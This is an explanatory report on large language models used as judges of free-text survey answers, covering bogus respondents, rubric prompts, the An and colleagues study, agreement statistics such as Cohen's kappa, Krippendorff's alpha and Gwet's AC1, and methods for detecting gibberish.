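# Large language models as zero-shot judges of free-text quality, compared with crowd workers and experts

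## Judging free-text answers: the task, the judges and the reference labels

A free-text answer is one that a respondent writes in their own words instead of picking it from a list. Survey researchers collect thousands of these answers, and some are useless, such as random keystrokes, remarks on another subject, or a single word where the question asked for reasons. Researchers have to find the useless answers before they start the analysis, and for a long time they relied on people to read them all. In the last few years they have also used large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often giving them only written instructions. To test a model, they compare its judgments with labels that people have given to the same answers.

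### Why surveys ask open questions

Giving people a list of options changes their answers. The Pew Research Center guide *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from a poll after the 2008 US presidential election, which asked voters what one issue had mattered most to their vote. When the economy was one of five listed issues, 58% chose it. When voters answered in their own words, 35% named the economy and 43% named something that was not on the list.

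Haaland, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data*, review the use of open questions in economics and defend them on the same two grounds, that the question does not suggest an answer and that the researcher need not know the possible answers beforehand. They also list considerable drawbacks. Writing takes more effort than ticking a box, and people differ in how much effort they will make. Answers are noisier, more people skip the question, and researchers must code the text (sort it into categories) before they can count the answers.

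### What bad answers do to the results

The best-known figures on bogus respondents come from *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020), a Pew study of more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. Three were opt-in samples, whose members sign themselves up to take surveys for rewards. One was a crowdsourcing site, where workers do small paid tasks. For the other two, pollsters drew home addresses at random and recruited the residents offline. The study counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, reported living outside the United States, repeatedly gave answers that did not fit the question, or approved of everything. Bogus respondents made up 4% to 6% of the opt-in samples, 7% of the crowdsourced sample and 1% of each address-recruited sample.

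These shares are small, but the errors do not cancel out. Removing the bogus cases lowered the share of people who thought the country was heading in the right direction by two percentage points in each opt-in sample and four in the crowdsourced one, but did not change it in the address-recruited samples. Part of this drop follows from the definition, since approving of everything was one way to count as bogus. But even after Kennedy and colleagues set aside the always-approving cases, 71% of the remaining respondents with several off-question answers approved of the 2010 health care law, compared with 50% of the public in a good poll of the time. The usual automatic checks missed most bogus respondents, with 84% passing an attention check and 87% passing a check for answering too fast.

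For the same study, Pew Research Center researchers read all 375,834 answers to six open questions and sorted them by hand as responsive, not matching the question, gibberish or no answer. Gibberish, defined as text that makes no sense in any language the survey accepts, was rare, and at most 1% of any sample gave it more than once. Readable answers that had nothing to do with the question were a larger problem. Between 2% and 4% of opt-in respondents gave them repeatedly, compared with a share that rounds to zero in the address-recruited samples. Some wrote product reviews, and others pasted in text from the web, including 117 people who answered a question about elected leaders in Washington with passages from biographies of George Washington.

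"Don't know" is harder to classify. Survey researchers can class it as soft nonresponse, along with refusals, gibberish and other text that fills the box without answering the question. In the Pew data, 13% to 19% of the address-recruited respondents left two or more questions blank or gave a "don't know" or a refusal, compared with 1% to 2% of the opt-in respondents, because the first group had been told that they could skip questions and the second had to answer. A judge that counted every "don't know" as a bad answer would therefore have rated the most trustworthy samples lowest.

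A newer Pew study treats such answers as unproblematic for this reason. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed an opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults from November 2024, with one open question about what politicians should know about the respondent's situation. Of the answers, 12% were problematic: 7% were miscellaneous non sequiturs, 2% generic praise such as "Very good", 2% gibberish and 1% probably written by AI. Respondents who gave problematic answers favoured Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by 29 points, while the sample as a whole was evenly split. Mercer does not attribute this to partisanship, because similar respondents in an earlier study had claimed to vote for Joe Biden; they seem to name whoever won. The 12% is not comparable with the 2% to 4% from 2020, which counted only people who repeatedly gave answers that did not address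 the question. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* of May 2026, Courtney Kennedy, who led the 2020 study, said that respondents' habit of answering "yes" to everything had led to false conclusions and to news stories that outlets had to retract.

### The LLM judge

People read every answer in Pew's 2020 study. In the other Pew study, OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted most of the answers behind the 12%. GPT-4o was used as an LLM judge, which is a large language model that a researcher prompts to label or score a text. A judge is zero-shot if the prompt contains instructions but no labelled examples of the task, and few-shot if it contains some examples.

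A zero-shot prompt can be very short. This one is made up, but the answer in it is real and comes from the 2020 study:

> A survey asked people which big city was nearest to where they grew up. One person answered: "ALL SERVICES SOUNDS VERY GOOD". Does the answer address the question? Ignore spelling and grammar. Reply in JSON with a verdict (true or false) and a one-sentence reason.

A typical reply would be `{"verdict": false, "reason": "The answer praises a service and names no city."}`. The reply is in JSON, a format that programs can read, so a script can send thousands of answers to the model one by one and collect the verdicts in a table.

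Most working prompts are longer, because "address the question" leaves a lot open to interpretation. Researchers add a rubric, a written description of what each score or label means. Rubrics usually illustrate each level with a sample answer, which blurs the line between zero-shot and few-shot prompts. The prompt that Pew Research Center published with Mercer's study gives GPT-4o four to nine sample answers for each of its six categories, 41 in all. Each sample is categorized as an answer to the same question the model was working on, so the prompt is few-shot by the strict definition. *Transparent Reference-free Automated Evaluation of Open-Ended User Survey Responses* (An, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a rubric for effort whose samples come mostly from reviews of a burger restaurant ("Liked the burger" earns 3 out of 7). When that rubric is applied to a question about hotels, the samples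 show the model how to use the scale without giving it examples of answers about hotels. For a researcher with a new survey, such a judge is still close to zero-shot, because no answers have to be labeled before starting.

Survey software already offers checks of this kind. Conjointly's *Sloppy open-end classification* describes a feature that uses an LLM to sort answers into careless, copy-pasted, keyjamming (gibberish) and good. Mercer reports that CloudResearch, which supplies survey samples, automatically checks an open answer before letting a respondent into the survey.

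### Human judges and reference labels

The labels used for comparison usually come from crowd workers or expert annotators. Researchers recruit crowd workers through an online platform and pay them per task. These workers usually have no special training. Expert annotators have professional knowledge of the field that will use the texts; for a customer survey, the expert might be a marketing researcher. Crowd workers cost less and are easier to recruit in large numbers, but they come from the same kind of platform that had the highest share of bogus respondents in Pew's 2020 study. Pew did not name the site it tested.

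Whichever group labels the answers, its verdict becomes the reference label against which a study scores the judge. Many papers call this label the "ground truth", which overstates its reliability. Mercer's study shows that a reference label can be wrong even when nobody is careless. Two reviewers independently coded 300 answers and agreed closely. The team then coded 900 more and treated all 1,200 labels as correct. It added a category for text that an AI had probably written only after this coding was finished. The human coders had put those answers under "relevant", so Pew Research Center merged the two categories when it scored GPT-4o. The score for the merged category therefore cannot show whether the model can distinguish AI text from human text, and there are no human labels to compare with the 1% figure for AI-written answers.

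The team also used the same 1,200 answers to improve the prompt. They looked at the cases where GPT-4o and the human coders differed, rewrote the instructions, and repeated this until they were satisfied. With the final prompt, GPT-4o matched the human codes in 89% of cases, but the prompt had been fitted to those cases, and agreement on new answers may well be lower. Haaland and colleagues recommend tuning the prompt on one set of labelled answers and keeping another for the final test. They also warn that coders can agree with one another and still share a bias, and that research assistants may secretly use an LLM to do their coding, in which case the study compares one model with another.

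### Precision and recall

If the judge's task is to flag bad answers, each answer falls into one of four cells. The numbers here are invented, but the share of bad answers is similar to the one Mercer found.

| | Reference label: bad | Reference label: good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the answer | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Judge lets it pass | 20 | 850 | 870 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

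Precision is the share of flagged answers that are actually bad, here 100 of 130, or 77%. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of bad answers that the judge flags, here 100 of 120, or 83%. The base rate is the share of all answers that are bad, here 12%. Low precision means the researcher throws away good answers, and low recall means bad ones stay in the data. Flagging more answers usually raises recall but lowers precision, and flagging fewer usually does the opposite.

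Studies often combine precision and recall in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.80 in this example. The score is convenient for ranking judges, but it does not show which of the two mistakes a judge tends to make. In these definitions, "really bad" means only "bad according to the reference label", so if the labeller was wrong and the judge was right, the disagreement still appears in the table as the judge's error.

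### The study by An and colleagues

Few studies have tested LLM judges on several qualities of real survey answers at once. In October 2025, An and colleagues published one that covered four: gibberish, relevance (how far an answer addresses the topic and purpose of the question), completeness (how far it covers every part of the question) and effort (how much thought the respondent put in, which a judge can only infer from the text).

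They used 275 English and 222 Korean answers from market research surveys. They developed the method on some of these and held back 94 English and 100 Korean answers for testing. They chose the answers to cover a range of question types, lengths and quality levels, so the mix does not reflect how often bad answers occur in an ordinary survey. A separate test for gibberish had 100 texts per language, half of them gibberish.

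One to three crowd workers from Prolific, a platform for recruiting paid study participants, labelled each answer in the English development set, and their scores were averaged. A single marketing expert labelled the English test set. The paper reports agreement between the expert and the crowd on English answers, so at least some of those answers must have both kinds of label. For Korean, crowd workers scored the individual qualities, while the expert judged only overall quality and whether to accept the answer. The expert read English translations of the Korean answers. ChatGPT drafted these translations, with instructions to preserve mistakes, and a bilingual reviewer corrected them.

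The LLM judge was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, run at temperature 0, a setting that makes the model pick the most likely next word each time instead of choosing partly by chance. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the results suggest what a cheap model could do then rather than the limits of LLM judges. The model scored effort from 0 to 7 and relevance and completeness from 0 to 4, while the human annotators scored all three from 0 to 2. Comparing these scores directly would mean little, and the study mainly compares how the judges rank the answers.

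The source warrants caution because its data are proprietary and contain confidential client information, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on the same answers, and because the two corresponding authors work for Nexxt Intelligence, the company that supplied the data. However, the paper prints its scoring prompts in full, so other researchers can try them on their own surveys.

Two of its examples show why the qualities need separate scores, since a single score would hide how the answers differ. A survey asked which reason for staying at a hotel was the most important, and why. One respondent wrote "i like the ambience and security". The LLM judge gave this 2 out of 7 for effort, 3 out of 4 for relevance and 2 out of 4 for completeness. The answer is on topic but thin, and it leaves out the "why". A Korean respondent, asked how a familiar flavour had affected the choice of a snack,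 compared two products in some detail but never quite addressed the choice. The judge gave this answer 5 out of 7 for effort but only 2 out of 4 for relevance.

The hotel answer also shows that a judge with a rubric does not always follow it. Under the effort rubric, an answer that mentions two aspects with little explanation gets a 4, which fits "ambience and security" fairly well. The judge mentioned both aspects in its justification but still gave the answer a 2. Under the relevance rubric, detail and reasoning should be disregarded, yet the judge withheld the top score because the respondent had not fully explained the choice. That is easier to defend, since respondents were asked why. A reader can catch these departures from the rubric only because the judge had to give reasons, but An and colleagues warn that these explanations are further output from the model and do not reveal how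 it reached the score.

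## Measures of agreement between judges

In the study by An and colleagues, the LLM judge and the human annotators scored answers on different scales. Two such judges could rank every answer in the same order and still rarely give the same score. Whether they agree depends on what the researcher wants to know, and different measures suit different questions. The choice of measure can greatly change the result. For a judge that never flags anything, one common measure can be 0.98 and another 0.

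### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of answers that two judges label the same way. In the previous section's invented table of 1,000 answers, the judge's label and the reference label were both "bad" for 100 answers and both "good" for 850, so they agreed on 95%. But some of those matches would happen by luck. If 88% of answers are good, a judge that says "good" 87% of the time without reading any of them will still be right about most.

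Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how far two judges agree beyond what luck would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the chance agreement, pₑ, which is what we would expect if each judge used each label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. In the invented table, 13% of answers are bad according to the judge and 12% according to the reference label. By chance, both labels would be "bad" for 0.13 × 0.12 = 1.6% of answers and "good" for 0.87 × 0.88 = 76.6%, so pₑ is about 0.78. Kappa is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), which here is (0.95 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or 0.77. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

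Suppose that 20 of 1,000 answers are gibberish and a judge passes all 1,000. It agrees with the reference label on 98% of them. Since the judge never flags anything, pₑ is (0 × 0.02) + (1 × 0.98) = 0.98, and kappa is 0. Kappa is the better guide here because the judge found none of the gibberish. For the same reason, the 89% agreement in Mercer's Pew study is hard to interpret without knowing how common the largest category was.

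In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared percentage agreement with kappa for 21 LLM judges. One of their tests was MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons in which experts had chosen the better of two chatbot replies. The judges matched the experts in 79% to 85% of cases, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but I think chance can explain only part of it.

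A percent agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.51 would require a chance agreement of 0.69. The paper describes the labels as evenly balanced between the first reply, the second reply and a tie, which would put chance agreement near one third. The percent agreement leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie, so if kappa includes them, the two figures describe different sets of comparisons.

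### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa in its basic form compares two judges who have both labelled everything. Crowd labels seldom look like that, because each worker usually sees only some of the answers. Krippendorff's alpha allows for any number of labellers and for missing labels. It measures how far a set of labels is from what chance alone would have produced. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

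α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed among labels for the same answer, and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if chance had distributed all the labels over the answers. With two judges, yes/no labels and nothing missing, this becomes

α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)

where n is the total number of labels (two per answer), d is the number of answers on which the judges differ, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of "no" and "yes" labels. In Krippendorff's own example, two people label ten items and agree on six, using "no" 14 times and "yes" 6 times. Alpha is 1 − (19 × 4) / (14 × 6), or 0.095, so 60% agreement is barely better than chance. The judge that passes all the gibberish gets an alpha of −0.01. This is slightly below its kappa because alpha pools the labels of both judges, while kappa keeps their label frequencies separate.

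Alpha also works for scores, but the researcher must decide how much each kind of disagreement counts. Every mismatch counts the same for unordered categories, while a mismatch between scores with equal steps is weighted by the square of their difference. In Krippendorff's worked example, the same set of ratings by four people gives an alpha of 0.74 when treated as unordered categories, 0.82 as ranks and 0.85 as scores with equal steps. A paper that reports an alpha should therefore name the version it used.

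### Closeness and order

Quadratic-weighted kappa measures how close two judges' scores are compared with chance. It squares the distance between scores, so a difference of two points counts four times as much as a difference of one. Like alpha, it equals 1 minus a ratio. The numerator is the average squared distance between the two judges' scores for the same text, and the denominator is the average squared distance when every score from one judge is paired with every score from the other.

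Rank correlations measure how closely two judges' scores put the answers in the same order. Spearman's rho is the correlation between the two judges' rankings of the answers. Kendall's tau is the share of answer pairs that the judges put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Common versions of both adjust for ties, which are frequent when annotators have only three scores to choose from. Both measures run from −1 to 1, but tau is usually lower on the same data, so a rho from one paper should not be compared with a tau from another. For effort in English, for example, An and colleagues report a rho of 0.82 and a tau of 0.72.

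A judge can get the order exactly right and the scores badly wrong:

| Answer | Human score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

The human and the judge both put C first and A last, so rho and tau are 1. But their scores for each item are two points apart, so the average squared distance is 4. Pairing every human score with every judge score gives nine squared distances (4, 1, 0, 9, 4, 1, 16, 9 and 4), which average 5.33. Quadratic-weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 4 / 5.33, or 0.25. Percent agreement and alpha for scores with equal steps are both 0.

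A researcher who only wants to reread the worst 5% of answers can use this judge as it is, because it ranks the answers correctly. But a rule that rejects every answer the judge scores below 2 would throw out A and B, which the human would keep. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports both kinds of measure for this reason. It also describes the opposite failure, in which a judge has a small average error but cannot tell good work from poor. For example, if people give nearly every answer a 3, a judge that always gives a 3 will seldom be far off.

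*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, also reports an ordinary kappa for the pass/fail decision, because judges' scores can correlate highly even when the judges disagree about which answers pass. In a survey, the equivalent decision is whether to keep an answer.

### The scores in An and colleagues' study

An and colleagues' results show a similar split between order and closeness:

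| | Spearman's rho | Quadratic-weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| English, effort | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| English, relevance | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| English, completeness | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Korean, effort | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Korean, relevance | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Korean, completeness | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The English rhos measure agreement between the judge and the marketing expert, and the Korean ones measure agreement between the judge and crowd workers. The paper describes the people behind the weighted kappas only as "human raters".

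The low kappas could mean that the judge is harsher or more lenient than people are. They could also come from the scales, since the judge used 0 to 7 or 0 to 4 and the humans used 0 to 2. The paper does not report how it aligned them. If it compared the raw numbers, even a perfect judge would have had a low kappa. Suppose a human gives 0, 1 and 2 equally often and the judge gives the same answers 0, 2 and 4. They rank the answers identically, but their weighted kappa is 0.62. On the effort scale, if the judge gives 0, 4 and 7 instead, it is 0.29.

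These values depend on how often each score occurs, so they are not enough to determine what An and colleagues did. If the team first reduced the judge's scores to three levels, the low kappas suggest a real difference in severity. A table of the judge's scores against the human scores would help settle this, but the paper does not include one. Until the method is known, the rank correlations are the stronger evidence, and they support only the claim that the judge ranks answers much as people do.

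### Comparing a judge with an average

Many studies average the scores of several people before comparing them with the judge. This is sensible, because individual quirks partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single rater, meaning the correlation between one rater's scores and another's. If r is 0.6, the average of three raters has a reliability of 1.8 / 2.2, or about 0.82. The formula assumes that the raters are equally good and that their errors are independent. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. The formula predicts a reliability of 0.996 for their mean, which is the figure the paper reports.

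Averaging the human ratings also makes the judge look better. An LLM judge that is exactly as good as one more human rater would have a correlation of 0.60 with any single rater, but 0.70 (the square root of 0.6 × 0.82) with the average of three. Comparing this 0.70 with a human-human correlation of 0.60 would wrongly suggest that the judge outperforms a human rater.

Some recent papers compare agreement between individual raters with a judge's agreement with the raters' consensus. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) measures human agreement as the average correlation between pairs of raters, but compares the judge with the consensus of all three. It calls human agreement "the practical ceiling" for a judge, but a judge compared with a consensus can exceed that ceiling without being better than a single rater. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*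 (2026) reports that an LLM judge correlated much better with the mean of 16 experts than single experts did with one another. Some of that advantage comes from using the mean. If single experts correlated at 0.6 with one another, an ordinary seventeenth expert would correlate at about 0.76 with the mean of the other 16.

A fairer test compares each person with the average of the others, then does the same for the judge. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) does this with 36 raters, and GPT-5 came closer to the group average than 29 of them. The paper also estimates how many people's ratings must be averaged to do as well as the judge. Adding people to the average helped substantially, while averaging several LLM judges helped only a little, possibly because their errors are less independent.

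The same caution applies to the crowd scores in An and colleagues' study, which average one to three workers per answer. For effort in English, the judge's rho with the crowd average is 0.81, and the crowd workers' agreement with one another is 0.80. If the 0.80 is the agreement between individual workers, the judge matched the crowd average slightly less well than an additional worker would have matched an average of two.

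### Kappa when one label is rare

Kappa depends on how common bad answers are, even if the judge's behaviour stays the same. For example, a judge that catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones has a kappa of 0.85 if half of the answers are bad, but 0.40 if 2% are. The drop reflects a real problem, since most of the answers flagged in the second case are good. A kappa from a test set that is half gibberish, like the one An and colleagues used, therefore would not apply to an ordinary survey.

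The problem is worse in small samples, where a single judgment can change kappa greatly. Suppose that 2 of 100 answers are gibberish and the judge raises no false alarms. Its kappa is 0 if it finds neither, 0.66 if it finds one and 1 if it finds both. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had this problem when they labelled 100 texts for each of 14 political science tasks. On a task about fiscal policy, they agreed with one another 88% of the time and had an alpha of 0.73. On a task about commercial issues, where positive labels were rare, they agreed 90% of the time but had an alpha of 0.37.

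Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. An extreme case appears in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), where nearly all the scores fell into one category. Two annotators gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but their weighted kappa was −0.11.

Some researchers therefore use other coefficients. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa and reports percent agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) is, for two labels, simply twice the percent agreement minus 1, so it adds no information. AC1, by the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

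AC1 = (pₒ − 2π(1 − π)) / (1 − 2π(1 − π))

where π is the average share of answers that the two judges flag. Gwet assumes that judges guess only on some answers and treats an even split between labels as a sign of guessing. When one label is rare, the chance term is therefore small and AC1 stays high.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 based on a case in which three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. For one feature, whether a trial had randomized individuals or communities, the observed agreement was 0.84, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. They consider this kappa misleading, but one evaluator never used the "community" label, while the other two used it four and six times. The evaluators agreed that such trials were rare, but that doesn't mean they agreed on which trials they were.

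Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, make the general objection that AC1 can be close to 1 when there is no association between two judges' labels. The gibberish example shows what this means in practice. The second judge in this table finds 10 of the 20 gibberish answers and wrongly flags 10 good ones:

| | Passes everything | Finds half the gibberish |
|---|---|---|
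| Percent agreement | 98% | 98% |
| Recall | 0% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.49 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

When the task is to find rare bad answers, AC1 does not distinguish a useless judge from one that finds half of them, which is a worse fault than kappa's instability. A researcher who gets a low kappa on skewed data should re-examine the counts, since switching to a coefficient that gives a higher value does not solve the problem.

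### Verbal grades

Papers often describe kappa values using Landis and Koch's scale, which labels 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

The grades also depend on things other than the judge's skill, including how common bad answers are and which coefficient is used. The judge that catches 90% of bad answers is graded "almost perfect" when half of the answers are bad and "fair" when 2% are. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, or "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, or "substantial", for the same diagnoses. Vach and Gerke object to using the scale for AC1 because Landis and Koch designed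 it for kappa. Even if everyone accepted a grade, a researcher could not tell from it whether a judge is good enough for a particular survey, because that depends on the consequences of the judge's mistakes.

### What to report

The raw table of the judge's labels against the reference labels is the most useful thing a study can publish. It takes up little space, and readers can calculate almost any of these measures from it, including ones the researchers did not report. For scores, the table should have a row for each human score and a column for each judge score, on the original scales.

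No single measure of agreement is enough, because each one misses something. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), the best models agreed with human ratings 79% of the time, while kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.44 and rho from 0.50 to 0.62 across the models. Readers could form quite different impressions depending on which figure they saw. Studies that use yes/no labels should report percent agreement, kappa, precision and recall. Studies that use scores should report one measure of whether judges rank the texts in the same order and one of how close their scores are.

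Each figure also needs a confidence interval. With 94 answers, a rho of 0.82 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.88, so the gap between 0.82 for effort and 0.86 for relevance in An and colleagues' English data may be due to chance. The paper gives intervals for the difference between its judge and the next-best method, but not for the correlations or weighted kappas. Researchers can get these intervals by bootstrapping: they repeatedly draw answers at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the measure each time.

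*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) is a good example of how to report agreement, despite having only 50 labelled items. It reports percent agreement, kappa and AC1 between its human raters, all with bootstrap intervals. It also reports how much more often each LLM judge called a response appropriate than the humans did, a direct measure of leniency.

Human-human agreement should be measured on the same items and with the same instructions that the judge received, and should compare individuals with individuals or averages with averages. A general benchmark is inadequate because human agreement varies widely by task. Across Nakamura and colleagues' 14 tasks, alpha between the human labellers ranged from 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. A judge with an alpha of 0.4 would be well below the human level on the campaigning task and far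 above it on the rhetoric task, where the human labellers agreed no more than expected by chance and their labels were therefore not a reliable standard.

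## Gibberish: definition and detection

Of the four qualities that An and colleagues tested, gibberish requires the least interpretation. Someone who types "asdf" has not answered, whatever the question was. It is harder to distinguish gibberish from slang, typing errors, "don't know" and sentences that are merely strange. Simple software could detect gibberish long before LLMs existed, so an LLM judge should be compared with such software as well as with people.

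### The categories of soft nonresponse

The National Center for Health Statistics' *SANDS* is a language model that a US government agency trained to find useless answers to open questions. Its developers, Smith, Cibelli Hibben and colleagues (2023), in *Towards High-Quality Open-Ended Data*, divide soft nonresponse into four categories and call everything else valid:

| Category | Meaning | Examples |
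|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Text typed without regard for English syntax | "ksdhfkshgk" |
| Uncertainty | The respondent does not know the answer or does not understand the question | "I dont know", "unsure what you are asking" |
| Refusal | Valid English that declines to answer or has no connection with the question | "Because", "Meow" |
| High-risk | Text that may be valid, depending on the question | "Necessity", "I am a cucumber" |

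Five researchers used this scheme to code answers for training the model. *A Semi-Automated Nonresponse Detection for Surveys (SANDS) model for open-response data* (Cibelli Hibben, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports good consistency among them on gibberish, uncertainty and refusal, but less when they had to choose between "high-risk" and "valid".

Under the agency's definition, a good answer in Spanish could count as gibberish because it disregards English syntax. Pew's 2020 definition avoids this by allowing any language the survey accepts. When respondents answered "How would you say you are feeling today?" with "si", Kennedy and colleagues treated it like "yes", a real word that did not fit the question.

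The two teams would also disagree about word salad. One Pew respondent named the nearest big city as "I love love joe and ahhh so much fun and joe and joe joe". Kennedy and colleagues think such answers come from people repeatedly tapping the next word their phone suggests, and 99% of the respondents who gave several of them were on a phone or tablet. They counted these answers as non sequiturs, but under the agency's definition they could easily be gibberish. Shares of gibberish are therefore not directly comparable between studies.

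Distinguishing gibberish from "don't know" and misspelt answers matters because "don't know" can be a finding and a misspelt answer is usable data. Some rubrics don't separate gibberish from "don't know". In An and colleagues' completeness rubric, "fdsa" and "I don't know" both score 0 out of 4, so a researcher who has only that score cannot tell a careless respondent from an honest one.

### Five test cases

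"asdf" is gibberish by any definition. Readers understand "lol", so it isn't gibberish, although it rarely answers a survey question. "idk" means "I don't know" and belongs in the uncertainty category.

The agency's survey on the coronavirus pandemic asked respondents to explain when the pandemic had begun or first affected them, and one answered "because i sdyaty jhome". Two of the four words are not English, but most readers will guess something like "because I stay at home". *Toward a semi-automated item nonresponse detector model for open-response data* (Cibelli Hibben, Smith and colleagues, 2022) reports that human coders accepted the answer but an early version of SANDS flagged it. A workable rule is to treat text as a typing error if a reader can recover the intended words, and as gibberish otherwise.

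Grammatical nonsense is the hardest case. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) describes an informal experiment in which people and GPT-5 tried to write grammatical but meaningless sentences. One result was "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins", which has English words and correct syntax but no clear meaning.

Context can change whether people judge a sentence to be nonsense. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) asked crowd workers to rate odd sentences from 1 (nonsensical) to 7 (makes sense). Both raters gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" a 1. After they read a short story in which lightning made the objects in a portrait seem to run, the rating rose to 6. Across all the sentences, the average rose from about 3.9 without a context to about 5.4 with one written by an LLM.

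Whether a survey answer makes sense can depend on the question. "I am a cucumber" is useless as a reason for staying at home but could be a good answer to a question about fancy dress. The label "gibberish" is therefore best kept for text whose words cannot be recovered. Grammatical nonsense is better judged for relevance, because that judgment takes the question into account.

### Regular expressions

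The oldest method looks for fixed patterns, written as regular expressions. A regular expression is a formula that describes a set of strings, such as "any text of one or two characters". *Higher data quality in web probing with EvalAnswer* (Kaczmirek, Meitinger and Behr, 2017) presents a tool with 69 such patterns for English, 74 for German and 47 for Spanish. EvalAnswer runs while people fill in the survey. If an answer matches a pattern, the respondent sees the question again with a request such as "Please answer in a bit more detail". A false alarm takes some of the respondent's time, but the researcher does not lose the answer.

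The tool treats an answer as "not a word" if it has at most two characters or contains no vowels. This catches "dfgjh" but not "asdf", which starts with a vowel and so matches the pattern for single-word answers, as "economy" does. The table applies the printed patterns to the five test cases. Its last column shows how many of the words are in an ordinary English word list, which is the basis of another method.

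| Text | Best label | EvalAnswer | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|
| asdf | Gibberish | Single word | 0 of 1 |
| lol | Slang | Single word | 0 of 1 |
| idk | Don't know | Don't know | 0 of 1 |
| because i sdyaty jhome | Valid, with typing errors | No match | 2 of 4 |
| Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins | Grammatical nonsense | No match | 6 of 6 |

Kaczmirek and colleagues compared the tool with human coders on 14 sets of German answers and found agreement of 89% to 98%. These figures cover every kind of nonresponse, so they do not measure how well the tool finds gibberish.

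Cibelli Hibben and colleagues recorded the tool's mistakes on English answers about the pandemic. It missed "I dunno" and "no clue" because no pattern covered those wordings. It flagged the valid answers "quarantine" and "furloughed" because they were single words. The phrase "unsure how this country is going to fare" also led it to flag a long answer about not being able to visit grandsons. The tool's default settings would prevent this last mistake by exempting answers of more than 50 characters, but that exemption also lets through gibberish of the same length.

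The printed patterns have other flaws. One flags "because" followed by up to two words, so it would flag "because of covid". "Dffvdgggugcfhdggv Jr ffv. .", a real gibberish response from the Pew study, matches no pattern because it contains a vowel and is more than one word. Developers can patch each flaw with another pattern, but respondents will keep typing new kinds of meaningless answers that the patterns miss.

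### Letter pairs

A Markov model replaces the list of patterns with statistics about which letters follow which. Appen's *Text Utterance Collection Smart Validators*, the documentation for a commercial tool, describes how such a model is trained. The program counts every pair of neighbouring characters, including spaces, in a large sample of English. It then uses the counts to calculate, for each character, the probability of every possible next character.

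To score a new text, the program looks up the probability of each pair, takes the logarithms and averages them:

L = [ln P(c₂ | c₁) + ln P(c₃ | c₂) + … + ln P(cₙ | cₙ₋₁)] / (n − 1)

Here c₁ to cₙ are the characters of the text, and P(c₂ | c₁) is the probability that c₂ follows c₁. Averaging keeps long texts from scoring lower just because they have more pairs. With made-up but plausible probabilities, the calculation for two short strings is:

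| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Average log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| home | h→o: 0.08 | o→m: 0.06 | m→e: 0.25 | −2.24 |
| asdf | a→s: 0.10 | s→d: 0.002 | d→f: 0.003 | −4.78 |

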